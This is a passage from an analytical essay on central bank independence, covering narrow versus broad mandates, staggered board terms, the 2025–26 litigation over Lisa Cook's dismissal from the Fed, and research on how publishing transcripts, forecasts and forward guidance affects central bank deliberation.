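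Reuters' *Election race stokes investor fears on policy backflips* reported that analysts at the bank Westpac expect inflation to return to target slightly more slowly if this objective is restored. So the wording probably affects interest rates, but less than the political fight over it suggests.

### The case for a single goal

A narrow mandate is attractive mainly because people can tell whether the bank has done its job. If the bank has one goal, measured by one number, officials can't excuse high inflation by pointing to low unemployment, or the reverse, as they could with two goals.

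A narrow mandate also leaves officials with fewer political choices. Deciding how many jobs it is worth losing to bring inflation down a year sooner means deciding whose interests count for more, and training in economics does not qualify anyone to make that decision for the public. If the legislature ranks the goals, it makes at least part of the decision itself.

Both advantages shrink once the mandate allows for delay, as any sensible mandate must. In the example above, officials who choose between one year and three are also choosing between 8% and 6.5% unemployment, however the law ranks their goals. They can describe the decision as a technical judgment about the medium term, which makes the choice about unemployment harder to notice and challenge.

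The Fed shows that a numerical target can do little to constrain a central bank if it has no deadline. In August 2026 its new chair, Kevin Warsh, said that responsibility for 65 months of elevated inflation "sits squarely with the central bank", as The Ritz Herald's *Fed Chair Warsh Says Inflation Must Be the Central Bank's Main Focus* reported. Inflation was then 3.7%. When someone later asked him why the Fed had not raised rates further, he replied that price stability was not about a "fixed individual date on a calendar", according to Mint's *US Fed Chair Kevin Warsh to bring major change*. This is reasonable economics, but without a deadline Congress can never say that the Fed has failed to meet its target.

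Some investors have concluded that the Fed's inflation target has already changed. The Big Picture's *3% Is the New 2%* (2026) calls 2% a made-up number and 3% the real target. It quotes Roger Ferguson, a former Fed vice chairman, who traced the 2% figure to an offhand comment in a television interview. That origin matters little, because any target within a sensible range is somewhat arbitrary. A better argument for a higher target is that it would leave more room to cut interest rates in a recession. But if the Fed raised its target now, after missing it for more than five years, people would expect it to do the same after the next miss and would find the new target hard to believe.

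Warsh has ruled out a change for now. Fortune (2026) reported that he called 2% a "firm, fixed target", measured by the Fed's usual price index. In July he had mused about alternatives, according to Axios' *Why Fed chief Kevin Warsh turned to Central Banking 101* (2026). Moving to an index that runs half a point lower would loosen policy as much as raising the target to 2.5%. In Britain the chancellor would have to make such a change, in public, whereas the Fed chose both its target and its index.

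### What a single number leaves out

The best theoretical case against narrow targets comes from *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher, for example, can raise test scores or encourage curiosity, but the school can measure only the scores.

Suppose an official works on both controlling inflation, which is measurable, and keeping banks safe, which is not. Without any reward, the official willingly works ten hours a day, does not mind how they are divided, and will spend five on each task if asked. Working longer than ten hours creates a disutility of (h − 10)²/2, where h is total hours.

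If the official is now offered a reward of 2 for each hour spent on inflation, they work until the strain of another hour equals the reward, which happens at h = 12. All twelve hours go to inflation, because an hour spent on bank safety is just as tiring and earns nothing. If the public needs both tasks done, so that its benefit is the product of the hours spent on each, that benefit falls from 25 to zero. Even with a reward of 0.1, the official would work 10.1 hours and spend none of them on the banks.

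Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a flat salary, even when it can measure one of a worker's tasks perfectly. Another option is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

The effect in practice must be milder, because few central bankers receive a bonus for low inflation and work on one task often helps with the other. But they do care about their reputations and about what legislators will ask them. Bailey says that central banks relatively neglected financial stability before the 2008 crisis, as the model would predict. This is not strong evidence for the model, because the Fed had no published inflation target before 2008 and did not prevent the crisis either. A widespread belief that banks had become safer would explain the neglect at central banks both with and without published targets.

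Supporters of broad mandates also appeal to legitimacy. Chris Hipkins, New Zealand's Labour leader, defended the employment objective as mainstream, citing Australia and the United States. People may more readily accept an unelected body that has a legal duty to consider their jobs. But the same duty gives that body more discretion over who is made worse off by its decisions. A ranked mandate like the Bank of England's seems a fair compromise, since officials must consider employment but the legislature has decided which goal takes priority.

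### Financial stability

Such a ranking does not help with financial stability, which has no agreed measure. In a 2026 speech at Columbia University, *Central Bank Independence – in Need of Further Thinking*, Bailey argued that for this reason a government makes "a less robust contract" with the central bank when it delegates financial stability than when it delegates monetary policy.

The instruments differ too. An interest rate affects everyone, so few firms have a distinct private interest in it. Financial stability policy works through many rules that each affect particular firms, such as how much of their lending banks must fund with their own capital. Those firms lobby directly, and ministers have to decide whether to side with them or the central bank. Bailey says the lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes, which is when supervisors should be building up defences. Supervisors under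 this pressure have no equivalent of an inflation target to cite, so they can only argue from the risk of a crisis that may never come.

The goals can also conflict. Higher interest rates reduce the value of bonds that banks already own, which contributed to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Kaplan (2025) argues in *The Fed's Mandate Trilemma & The Evolution of Central Banking* that pursuing financial stability alongside jobs and prices has led the Fed to keep credit easy for too long.

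Bailey wants to overcome this by giving central banks a single objective, the value of money. Monetary policy would protect its real value, or what a pound can buy. Financial stability policy would protect its nominal value, so that a pound in one bank account is always worth the same as a pound in another. He thinks this would stop people from treating financial stability as a distraction from the central bank's real work.

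This is an appealing description of what central banks do, but it would give the public little to judge them by. British savers got their money back when banks failed in 2008, so their deposits kept their nominal value through the worst financial crisis in decades. A central bank could meet the objective perfectly by rescuing every bank, which would encourage them to take more risk. Bailey concedes that stable money may be necessary but not sufficient, and leaves open whether the objective should be only about money.

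Wilkins, by contrast, argued in her presentation comparing the two mandates that central banks should keep them distinct in design and communication, even though monetary policy cannot work without financial stability. Since nobody can measure the result, she would have outsiders check the process. Before using an extraordinary tool, a central bank would state whether it was acting for monetary policy or financial stability, publish its reasons, assess costs and benefits, and plan how to stop. Independent reviewers would examine the decision afterwards. According to a summary by the Hoover Institution (2026), which hosted the conference, she said that no student should set and grade their own exam. She also praised the Bank of England for keeping its head of bank regulation separate from the committee that sets interest rates, which is close to Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of dividing the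 tasks.

Wilkins's approach looks more workable, though checking the process can also mislead. A reviewer who counted findings would have thought Silicon Valley Bank was closely supervised. At the same conference, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said supervisors had made more than thirty findings about the bank before it failed. Only a handful concerned the risk that caused the failure, and nobody acted on those.

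### Climate

The ECB's climate measures test whether a narrow mandate keeps a central bank's work narrow. The ECB has tilted its corporate bond holdings towards companies with better climate records, added climate to its rules on collateral (the assets that banks pledge when they borrow from it) and run climate stress tests on banks. In *Lessons from Europe on the Limits of Central Bank Independence*, Garicano (2026) identifies two legal justifications for these measures. One is the ECB's duty to support the EU's general economic policies. The other is the argument that climate change threatens banks, that weaker banks pass on interest rate changes less reliably, and that the ECB therefore cannot control inflation without considering the climate. Garicano objects that a central bank that can construct such arguments for itself can justify almost anything.

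Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, argues that fossil fuels drove the inflation of 2021 and 2022, so cleaner energy would help keep prices stable. Garicano replies that inflation fell from 10.6% in October 2022 to 2.4% in December 2024 while Europe's dependence on fossil fuels barely changed. That shows Europe could reduce inflation without cleaner energy, but it does not refute the claim that cleaner energy would make future shocks smaller. The oil shock of 2026 makes that claim more plausible. Garicano's better point is that many policies affect prices but few of them belong to central banks. For example, building more houses would lower rents, but granting planning permission is not considered the ECB's job.

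The record gives little support to Garicano's belief that the Fed's two goals restrain it better because each limits the other. By his own figures, the assets of the ECB and the euro area's national central banks grew from €1.5 trillion to €8.8 trillion, and the Fed's grew to a similar size under its broader mandate. Soomin Shin, another legal scholar in The Regulatory Review's survey, argues that the Fed already has the authority to copy the ECB's climate rules on collateral. Garicano is more convincing when he says that narrowing the mandate achieves little unless legislators also limit the tools, for instance by setting an expiry date for every emergency programme.

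Britain broadened its central bank's mandate more democratically. In March 2021 the chancellor changed the Bank of England's remit so that the economic policy it had to support included the transition to net zero emissions, and the Bank then began favouring greener companies in its bond portfolio. Voters who disliked this could hold the chancellor responsible, and a later chancellor could reverse the change.

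## Appointment, terms of office and removal

Two officials with the same mandate can set very different interest rates. A government that cannot easily rewrite the mandate may therefore try to replace the people who carry it out. Rules on appointment and dismissal slow this down by giving each government only a few seats to fill and preventing it from removing the other members.

### How long it takes to fill a board

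Congress staggered the 14-year terms of the Fed's seven governors so that one ends every two years, in January of an even-numbered year. If the terms all began together, one president would choose the whole board and the next two might choose nobody. Under the staggered schedule, a president fills two seats in a four-year term, and a two-term president fills the fourth seat, which makes a majority, only about a year before leaving office.

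In general, a board with n seats and terms of T years has an opening every T/n years. The table applies this formula to the Fed, the ECB's Executive Board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection. The FTC has five seats and staggered seven-year terms, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

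| Board | Seats | Term | A seat opens every | Openings cover a majority in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board of Governors | 7 | 14 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| ECB Executive Board | 6 | 8 years | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |

The ECB is safer than its row in the table suggests, because the leaders of the euro-area countries choose its members jointly and no single government can fill the seats alone.

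These figures hold only if everyone serves a full term. If governors leave after seven years on average, about one seat on the Fed's board opens each year, and a president can appoint a majority in a single term. This is roughly what has happened. Donald Trump, in his first term, and Joe Biden each appointed four new governors.

The law limits the damage by counting each term from the end of the previous one, so a replacement serves only the remainder. But a governor with a short remainder needs the president's support to stay on, and Congress chose long terms to prevent that kind of dependence. Lisa Cook was in this position after Biden appointed her in 2022 to serve the last two years of a term that Janet Yellen had left unfinished. A year later he nominated her for the full term that followed, which runs to 2038.

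Members of the ECB's Executive Board serve a single eight-year term, so they cannot win reappointment by pleasing politicians, though they may still think about their next employer. Only the European Court of Justice can dismiss them, and only at the request of the ECB's own governing bodies, for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

### Twelve votes and a chair

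Staggered terms spread control over time, and committees also divide it among several people. Suppose seven committee members want interest rates of 3%, 3.25%, 3.5%, 3.75%, 4%, 4.25% and 4.5%. Majority voting should lead to about 3.75%, the middle preference. If a president replaces the member who wants 4.5% with someone who wants 1%, the middle preference falls only to 3.5%. If the replaced member had set the rate alone, the same appointment would have cut it from 4.5% to 1%.

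In practice, committee members persuade one another and often defer to the chair, but the arithmetic still shows why the votes of the regional bank presidents matter. Neither the US president nor the Senate chooses the five who vote, so a US president who wanted a majority of the twelve votes without their help would need the loyalty of all seven governors.

However, a majority of the board has more power than its four votes suggest. The board approves the appointment of regional bank presidents and can also suspend or remove them. Congress gave it the power to suspend or remove presidents in 1913, and Justice Clarence Thomas listed that power in his dissent when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on Cook's dismissal. Four determined governors could use it to change the regional presidents' votes. That would be extraordinary, but the presidents' legal protection depends heavily on who sits on the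 board.

The president chooses the chair from among the governors, with the Senate's consent, for a separate four-year term. A former chair can stay on as an ordinary governor, so replacing the chair does not always open a seat on the board. The chair runs the meetings and speaks for the Fed but has only one vote. Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, became chair on 22 May 2026. The committee still raised rates that September, although Trump had pressed for lower ones.

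On 28 October the Fed's rate-setting committee voted 10–2 to keep its main rate between 3.75% and 4%, according to *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), an article for German investors. Cook and Beth Hammack, who heads the Cleveland Fed, wanted an immediate rise. If a Trump appointee had held Cook's seat and voted with the majority, the decision would have been the same, so removing one governor matters less for the vote than for what the other governors learn from it.

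### Whether appointments change policy

The turnover of governors is an imperfect measure of political control, partly because governors can lose their jobs over high inflation. In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan studied 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation made a change of governor more likely. High turnover is still better evidence of dependence than low turnover is of independence, because a government may keep an obedient governor for decades.

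A president can influence the Fed by pressuring its current members or by choosing new ones. Henry Chappell, Thomas Havrilesky and Rob McGregor compared these two routes in *Partisan Monetary Policies* (1993) by estimating how individual members of the rate-setting committee responded to the economy. They concluded that appointments were the main source of partisan differences in monetary policy. Their evidence is from before 1990, but it suggests that staggered terms do not keep politics out of monetary policy. Staggering spreads an election's effect on the committee over several years, which is arguably desirable in a democracy.

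### The dismissal of Lisa Cook

Staggered terms don't protect board members if a president can dismiss them at will. A term would then set only the maximum time an official can serve, as the U.S. Supreme Court majority noted, and a new president could remove all seven governors on the first day. The Federal Reserve Act prevents this by allowing removal only "for cause". It does not define cause, and for 111 years no president tried to remove a governor.

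On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who heads the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter online accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. In 2021, before she joined the Fed, Cook took out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan and, 14 days later, a $540,000 mortgage on one in Georgia. Pulte alleged that she had claimed both as her main home, which can get a borrower a lower interest rate. Cook denies fraud. Within half an hour of Pulte's post, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and on 25 August he sent her a letter dismissing her for cause.

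Cook sued, and in September a district judge ordered the Fed to let her keep working while the case continued. The judge held that cause for removal covers only what an official does in office, and that the Constitution entitled Cook to notice and a hearing. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order, but on 29 June 2026 the justices refused by 5 votes to 4, so Cook keeps her seat during the lawsuit. They did not decide whether Trump may dismiss her over the mortgages.

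The government had argued that courts could not review the president's view of what counts as cause, that almost any concern about an official's conduct would qualify, and that courts could not keep a dismissed governor in office while she sued. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, rejected all three arguments. Accepting any one of them, he said, would in effect let the president dismiss governors at will.

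The third argument could have decided the matter in practice, because a lawsuit can take years and an official who wins at the end may have little of the term left. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that in other cases the Court had let Trump keep dismissed officials out of office while they sued. Cook, by contrast, was still voting on interest rates fourteen months after her dismissal letter.

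### What counts as cause, and as a fair hearing

The government argued that cause meant any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not a policy disagreement. Cook argued that it meant only inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance (serious wrongdoing in office) or ineligibility for the post. The U.S. Supreme Court majority thought the government's test too lenient and Cook's too strict. It required "a substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question is whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit or whether the president simply wants a more agreeable replacement.

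Roberts justifies this threshold by its effect on the governors who stay. If any past mistake could justify dismissal, each of them would have that in mind when voting. A president could then influence all seven governors by searching one governor's records for mistakes.

Under the test, a court that found the allegation against Cook true could reasonably rule either way on whether it amounts to cause. Mortgage fraud is a serious crime, with penalties of up to 30 years in prison, and dishonesty about a loan bears on the work of someone who regulates banks. But the alleged conduct was private and came before she took office. No court has found that she committed fraud, and the record before the justices did not include the mortgage documents.

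The majority decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook a fair chance to respond. It relied on decisions from 1901 and 1903, under which an official with a fixed term must have notice and a hearing before removal. For Cook this meant at least an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so. An exchange of letters would be enough, and she had no right to a trial or a meeting with the president. Trump's social media post, which the government suggested had given her notice, neither explained the charge nor invited a reply.

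Thomas disagreed with nearly all of this. He pointed out that dozens of statutes expressly require notice and a hearing before removal. The Federal Reserve Act contains no such words, though Congress passed one of those statutes a month before it restored the Fed's for-cause rule in 1935. This is a good argument about the text. The majority answered that Congress had no need to repeat the default rule because the Court had already announced it. Thomas also wrote that the Court had never before upheld an order keeping an executive official in office after the president had dismissed them.

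Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought that the Court should have ruled only on the two points the district judge decided, and that the judge was wrong on both. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed. She added that the judge's order barred the Fed from removing Cook on "the grounds stated" in Trump's letter, so in her view even a perfect hearing would not let Trump dismiss Cook over the mortgages. The majority answered that neither side read the order this way and that Trump was free to try again.

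The Fed's independence was less precarious than the 5–4 vote suggests. Only Thomas would have held the for-cause rule unconstitutional. The government had not challenged it, and the other three dissenters objected to deciding the question in this case.

### The committee of inquiry

Trump tried again in October 2026, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). He set up a three-person "committee of inquiry" and called Cook to a White House hearing in early November. President Taft convened a body of the same name when he was considering whether to dismiss two officials, and Roberts had cited it as an example of a more formal process than the law requires.

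All three committee members have ties to Trump. Kevin Hassett is his top economic adviser, Andrea Lucas is his appointee as head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and Keith Sonderling is his pick for labor secretary. The committee will recommend whether there is cause to remove Cook, and Trump will decide. ABC News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) reported in mid-October that Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" but did not say whether she would attend the hearing.

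On 3 November the committee warned that it might draw "adverse inferences" if she stayed away. Three days later both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). In a letter released on 17 November, her lawyer Abbe Lowell declined on her behalf, calling the panel a façade for a decision Trump had already made. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* quotes him as saying that she had a duty to the Fed not to take part. She would reconsider only if the White House removed Hassett from the panel and changed its rules on disclosing evidence. *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* gives the new hearing date as 14 December 2026. As of 23 November the hearing was still scheduled and Cook was still in office. She had called for further rate rises three days earlier.

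The White House may well have met the minimum that the majority set, since Roberts did not say that the people hearing the charge had to be neutral. But a panel of the president's own appointees does little to show that he wants to remove Cook over her mortgages and not her votes, and Roberts wrote that judges need not be naive about such things. Cook avoids lending the hearing credibility by staying away, but she loses a chance to put her evidence on record before Trump decides. If he dismisses her, the courts will probably have to define cause. The investment bank TD Cowen put his chance of ousting her at about 25%.

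### Why the Fed is an exception

On the day it ruled for Cook, the Supreme Court ended the same kind of protection at the FTC. In March 2025 Trump had removed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, whom the law allowed him to remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026). The Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional, even though it specifies the permitted grounds in more detail than the Fed's "for cause".

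Roberts wrote this opinion too. He reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, as the FTC does. He concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the FTC's commissioners. He also argued, in a passage that Texas Standard quotes, that voters can hold a president responsible for what officials do only if the president can remove them.

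The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that courts at first applied that decision broadly to boards with several members. Congress relied on the decision when creating many later agencies, and under the reasoning in *Slaughter*, presidents can now dismiss the heads of most of them at will. The FTC's staggered terms remain in the statute, but a new president no longer has to wait for them to end.

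So far, the Court has exempted only the Fed from this rule. It left open the status of some specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, and of officials whose functions have traditionally been outside the executive branch. Anyone defending the independence of another agency will probably have to find a precedent from the country's early years, as Roberts did for the Fed.

He cited the First and Second Banks of the United States as precedent, and thought the Fed continues their independence in a more complex economy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added the practical argument that, if the Court had left the question open, a president might have tried to remove several governors at once and caused turmoil in the markets.

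Thomas called the two rulings contradictory. The Fed's board, like the FTC, writes binding rules and punishes those who break them. It can fine banks up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, bar individuals from working in banking and set the fees on debit-card payments. The First and Second Banks had no such powers. Roberts replied that they had acted as watchdogs over other banks, but Thomas is right that watching other banks differs from having legal authority to punish them.

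By Roberts's own account, the president could remove the five Second Bank directors he appointed, which further weakens the comparison. The bank was independent because private stockholders chose the other twenty. The early banks are therefore a much weaker precedent for protecting presidential appointees than for keeping money in private hands.

Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, asked in her dissent how history could support "both a categorical rule and a carveout". Only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined both majorities. The three liberal justices would have kept the protection at both agencies, and Thomas would have ended it at both. The best defence of the combined result is that presidents are unusually tempted to misuse monetary policy. This is a sensible reason for Congress to treat the Fed differently, but it does not explain why the Constitution would.

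It also covers only part of what the Fed does. In footnote 6 of the Cook opinion, the majority upheld the Fed with its present structure and enforcement powers but did not suggest that Congress could give it more powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Barrett asked whether all the Fed's existing powers are close enough to monetary policy and, if not, whether they survive only because they already exist, but the majority did not answer. If Congress gave the Fed a new regulatory job with little connection to interest rates, a company facing a penalty could argue that governors protected from dismissal have no right to impose it.

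## What central banks publish about their decisions

Rules make central bankers hard to dismiss, so the public has to rely on other ways of judging them, all of which require information. Transparency can mean publishing the objective, the forecast, the reasoning or the individual votes, and each has a different use.

If a committee raises its interest rate from 3.75% to 4%, anyone who knows that the objective is 2% inflation can check in two years whether the bank met it. A published forecast helps them distinguish a poor decision from a sensible one that was unlucky. The committee's reasoning helps them predict what it would do if oil prices jumped next month, and a legislator can use the votes to decide whom to question.

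Central banks often publish some details of their decisions and withhold others. The Fed names the members who voted for and against each decision. It also publishes a "dot plot", a chart of the interest rates that each official thinks appropriate over the next few years, but does not identify the officials. The European Central Bank explains its decisions at length but keeps the votes secret. Most members of its governing council run national central banks, and they might come under pressure at home if their votes were public. In that case, secrecy protects their independence but makes them somewhat less accountable.

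| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Quarterly, from individual officials, without names | Quarterly, from the committee | Quarterly, from staff |
| Written account of the meeting | After three weeks | Same day | After about four weeks |
| Votes by name | Same day | Same day | Not published |
| Transcripts | After five years | After eight years, for part of the discussion | None |

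All three used to publish less. The Fed issued its first post-meeting statement on 4 February 1994, according to AP's *Warsh's gamble* (2026). The statement announced the first rate rise in five years, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, never explained a decision to reporters on the record. Ben Bernanke introduced press conferences after every other meeting, and Jerome Powell held one after every meeting.

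Named votes don't fully show how much central bank officials disagree. UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes wide and lasting disagreements among Fed officials, many of them about how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down, on a committee that usually appears united in public. To learn what these officials really think, one has to know what they say in the meeting.

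### The transcripts nobody knew about

From the 1970s, Fed staff taped the rate-setting committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed staff erased the tapes afterwards. Staff did record over them, but first typed up the discussion almost word for word and kept a copy.

Most members learned of this on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be less secretive. Greenspan had told Gonzalez's committee that publishing members' half-formed ideas would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

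Researchers could therefore compare what officials said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they expected publication. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, started from the idea that members who care about their reputations will be more reluctant to disagree in public. They used Meade's record of 1,205 cases from the 1989 to 1997 transcripts, which noted whether a member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. This record captured far more disagreement than the formal votes did. They found that members voiced less dissent after 1993.

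A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of publicity, because other things changed too. Fed staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, and the Taylor rule, an influential formula for setting interest rates, came out that year and may have made discussions more technical everywhere. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore compares newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, so that anything that affected the whole committee would cancel out. Newcomers should react more strongly to publicity because outsiders have not yet made up their minds about them. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young, career-oriented president with a family to feed tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors.

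The study followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 for about four years on either side of the change. It counted words, questions and numbers, and used a program to group words that tend to occur together into 40 topics, such as regional conditions or financial markets. It analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members first describe the economy, largely from prepared remarks, and later respond to the chair's proposal for interest rates, which takes more improvising.

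The table gives each change as a percentage of the average before November 1993. The last column shows how much more or less a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed.

| | All members | Newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited when discussing the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited when discussing policy | +45% | +78% |
| Words spoken when discussing policy | +30% | No clear difference |
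| Separate statements when discussing policy | −16% | −34% |
| Questions when discussing policy | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared better, since they brought more data and covered a wider range of topics when describing the economy. In the policy discussion they gave a few long speeches, asked far fewer questions and kept closer to what their colleagues were talking about, so Greenspan's prediction was partly right.

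The evidence for a loss of dissent, which matters most, is much weaker than the evidence for a loss of questions and back-and-forth. A 3.5% change in the chance of going along with the chair is small, and the committee as a whole showed no clear change on this measure. When Hansen and colleagues used the original record of dissents in their own comparison, newcomers still appeared to dissent less, but the result was not statistically significant.

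They also checked their method by pretending that the change had happened in October 1990. As expected, almost no effects were significant. However, the estimated effect on newcomers' use of numbers when discussing the economy was about as large as the estimate for the actual date. They attribute this to noise and may be right, but the result makes that sign of better preparation less convincing.

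To find out whether better preparation outweighed conformity, the researchers measured influence with a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member counts as influential if others, especially influential others, go on to discuss the same topics. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan's topics at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how they measured similarity. The researchers concluded that the benefit of publicity was at least as strong as the harm.

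But I expect conformity to raise this measure too, because topics persist from one meeting to the next. A newcomer who echoes Greenspan in March will appear to have predicted what he talks about in May.

This is a weaker explanation for the result on influence within a single meeting, where newcomers' remarks on the economy had become less like everyone else's. Neither result shows whether the Fed set interest rates better.

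Publication can also move the real debate outside the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a governor in the late 1990s, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to say which way he was leaning. Regional presidents had less access to such talks, and the study's results were stronger with the governors excluded.

### Can a public forecast do harm?

In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued that a central bank's announcements can leave people worse informed, even if everyone interprets them rationally. Investors want to be right about the economy and to guess what other investors will do. A public forecast helps with both, since everybody has seen it, whereas private research helps only with the first. Investors therefore give the public forecast more weight than its accuracy deserves, and any error in it spreads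 to all of them.

In the model, each investor sees a public signal y and a private signal x about the state of the economy. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision α, the private one has precision β, and r is the weight that investors put on matching each other, each investor acts on the estimate

[αy + (1 − r)βx] / [α + (1 − r)β]

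An investor who cared only about being right would have r = 0. As r rises, the private signal counts for less. Matching other investors brings a private gain at someone else's expense, so society cares only about how far the estimates are from the truth. The average squared error is

[α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]²

The table sets β at 1 and r at three-quarters.

| Precision of the public signal | Weight investors give it | Weight it deserves | Average squared error |
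|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 0.22 |

In this model, a poor public forecast does harm, and many readers took the paper as a case against transparency. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the paper's own formulas favour transparency. Making the public signal more precise can increase the error only if investors care more about matching each other than about being right, and the signal is less than one-eighth as precise as each investor's private information. Publishing a signal at least as precise as the private one is always better than publishing nothing. The harmful case looks unlikely, because central banks employ hundreds of economists, and Christina and David Romer found in 2000 that the Fed's staff predicted inflation better than commercial forecasters.

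Svensson is right about forecasts of the economy, at least within this model, but the model leaves out a central bank that learns from markets. Morris and Shin addressed this in 2005, and Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair since May 2026, relies on similar reasoning. At his first press conference (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026), he called market prices probably the most important source of information for central bankers. He argued that the Fed cannot learn from markets if they are only "reflecting back what we've said". This argument applies most directly to announcements about the Fed's own future decisions.

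### Forward guidance and the inflation of 2021–22

Forward guidance is a statement about where interest rates are likely to go. It can be a forecast, which the central bank will revise when the economy changes, or a promise, which it intends to keep even if it would later prefer not to. A promise is useful when interest rates are already near zero, because the bank can still lower long-term rates by persuading people that short-term rates will stay low for years. Time inconsistency is a problem here too, since the bank may want to break the promise once the economy recovers. The promise achieves little if the bank remains free to change its mind, but a binding promise can do harm if the economy changes unexpectedly.

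In September 2020 the Fed said it expected to keep its rate near zero until the economy reached full employment and inflation had reached 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. Inflation passed 2% the following spring, but unemployment was still about 6%, so the guidance still implied keeping rates near zero. The Fed had also indicated that it would stop buying bonds before it raised rates. It was still buying them in February 2022, when consumer prices were 7.9% higher than a year earlier, and it first raised rates that March.

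The forecasts were badly wrong too. In March 2021 the median projection among Fed officials was for the rate to stay near zero through 2023. In December 2021 the median projection for the end of 2022 was 0.9%, but the actual rate was between 4.25% and 4.5%. Australia's central bank had said it did not expect to raise rates until 2024 at the earliest, then raised them in May 2022. Its governor, Philip Lowe, later apologised to people who had borrowed relying on that guidance.

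Warsh told the Senate in April 2026 that Fed officials stick to their forecasts for too long after publishing them (ECO, *A nova Fed de Warsh*, 2026). The record from 2021 supports his claim only loosely. Officials raised their interest rate projections every quarter from June that year, but never by enough. Most of them thought inflation would fade by itself, a mistake they could have made without publishing anything. Guidance also helped once the Fed changed course, because investors pushed up two-year borrowing costs months before the first rate rise. The conditions attached to the guidance probably delayed the Fed by some months. But they do not explain most of the inflation well, since it also surged in countries whose central banks had made less binding commitments.

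### Warsh in London and Washington

In 2014 the Bank of England asked Warsh, by then a former Fed governor, to review its transparency. The Bank was publishing minutes about two weeks after each decision and erasing its recordings of meetings. He recommended releasing the minutes with the decision and publishing, after about eight years, transcripts of the session in which members explain their votes. The earlier, freer discussion would stay off the record. The Bank adopted these proposals and cut its meetings from twelve a year to eight.

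This division fits the evidence from the Fed fairly well, since publicity improved prepared remarks but damaged improvised ones. Warsh doubted that inexperience would affect members beyond their first six months. Hansen and colleagues tested this by excluding each member until they had attended four meetings, and their results were weaker but mostly held.

*Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, by Hays, reports that Ellen Meade, a former Fed adviser who co-wrote the study on dissent, has wondered whether Warsh's 2014 review of the Bank of England hints at changes he has in mind for the Fed. She thinks he will want more open argument in meetings. So far the most visible changes have been to what the Fed tells outsiders. In June 2026 it cut its post-meeting statement to 132 words, from 341 in April, and dropped forward guidance. Warsh declined to submit his own projections,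 though the other 18 officials submitted theirs. He also set up a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the dot plot, minutes and transcripts.

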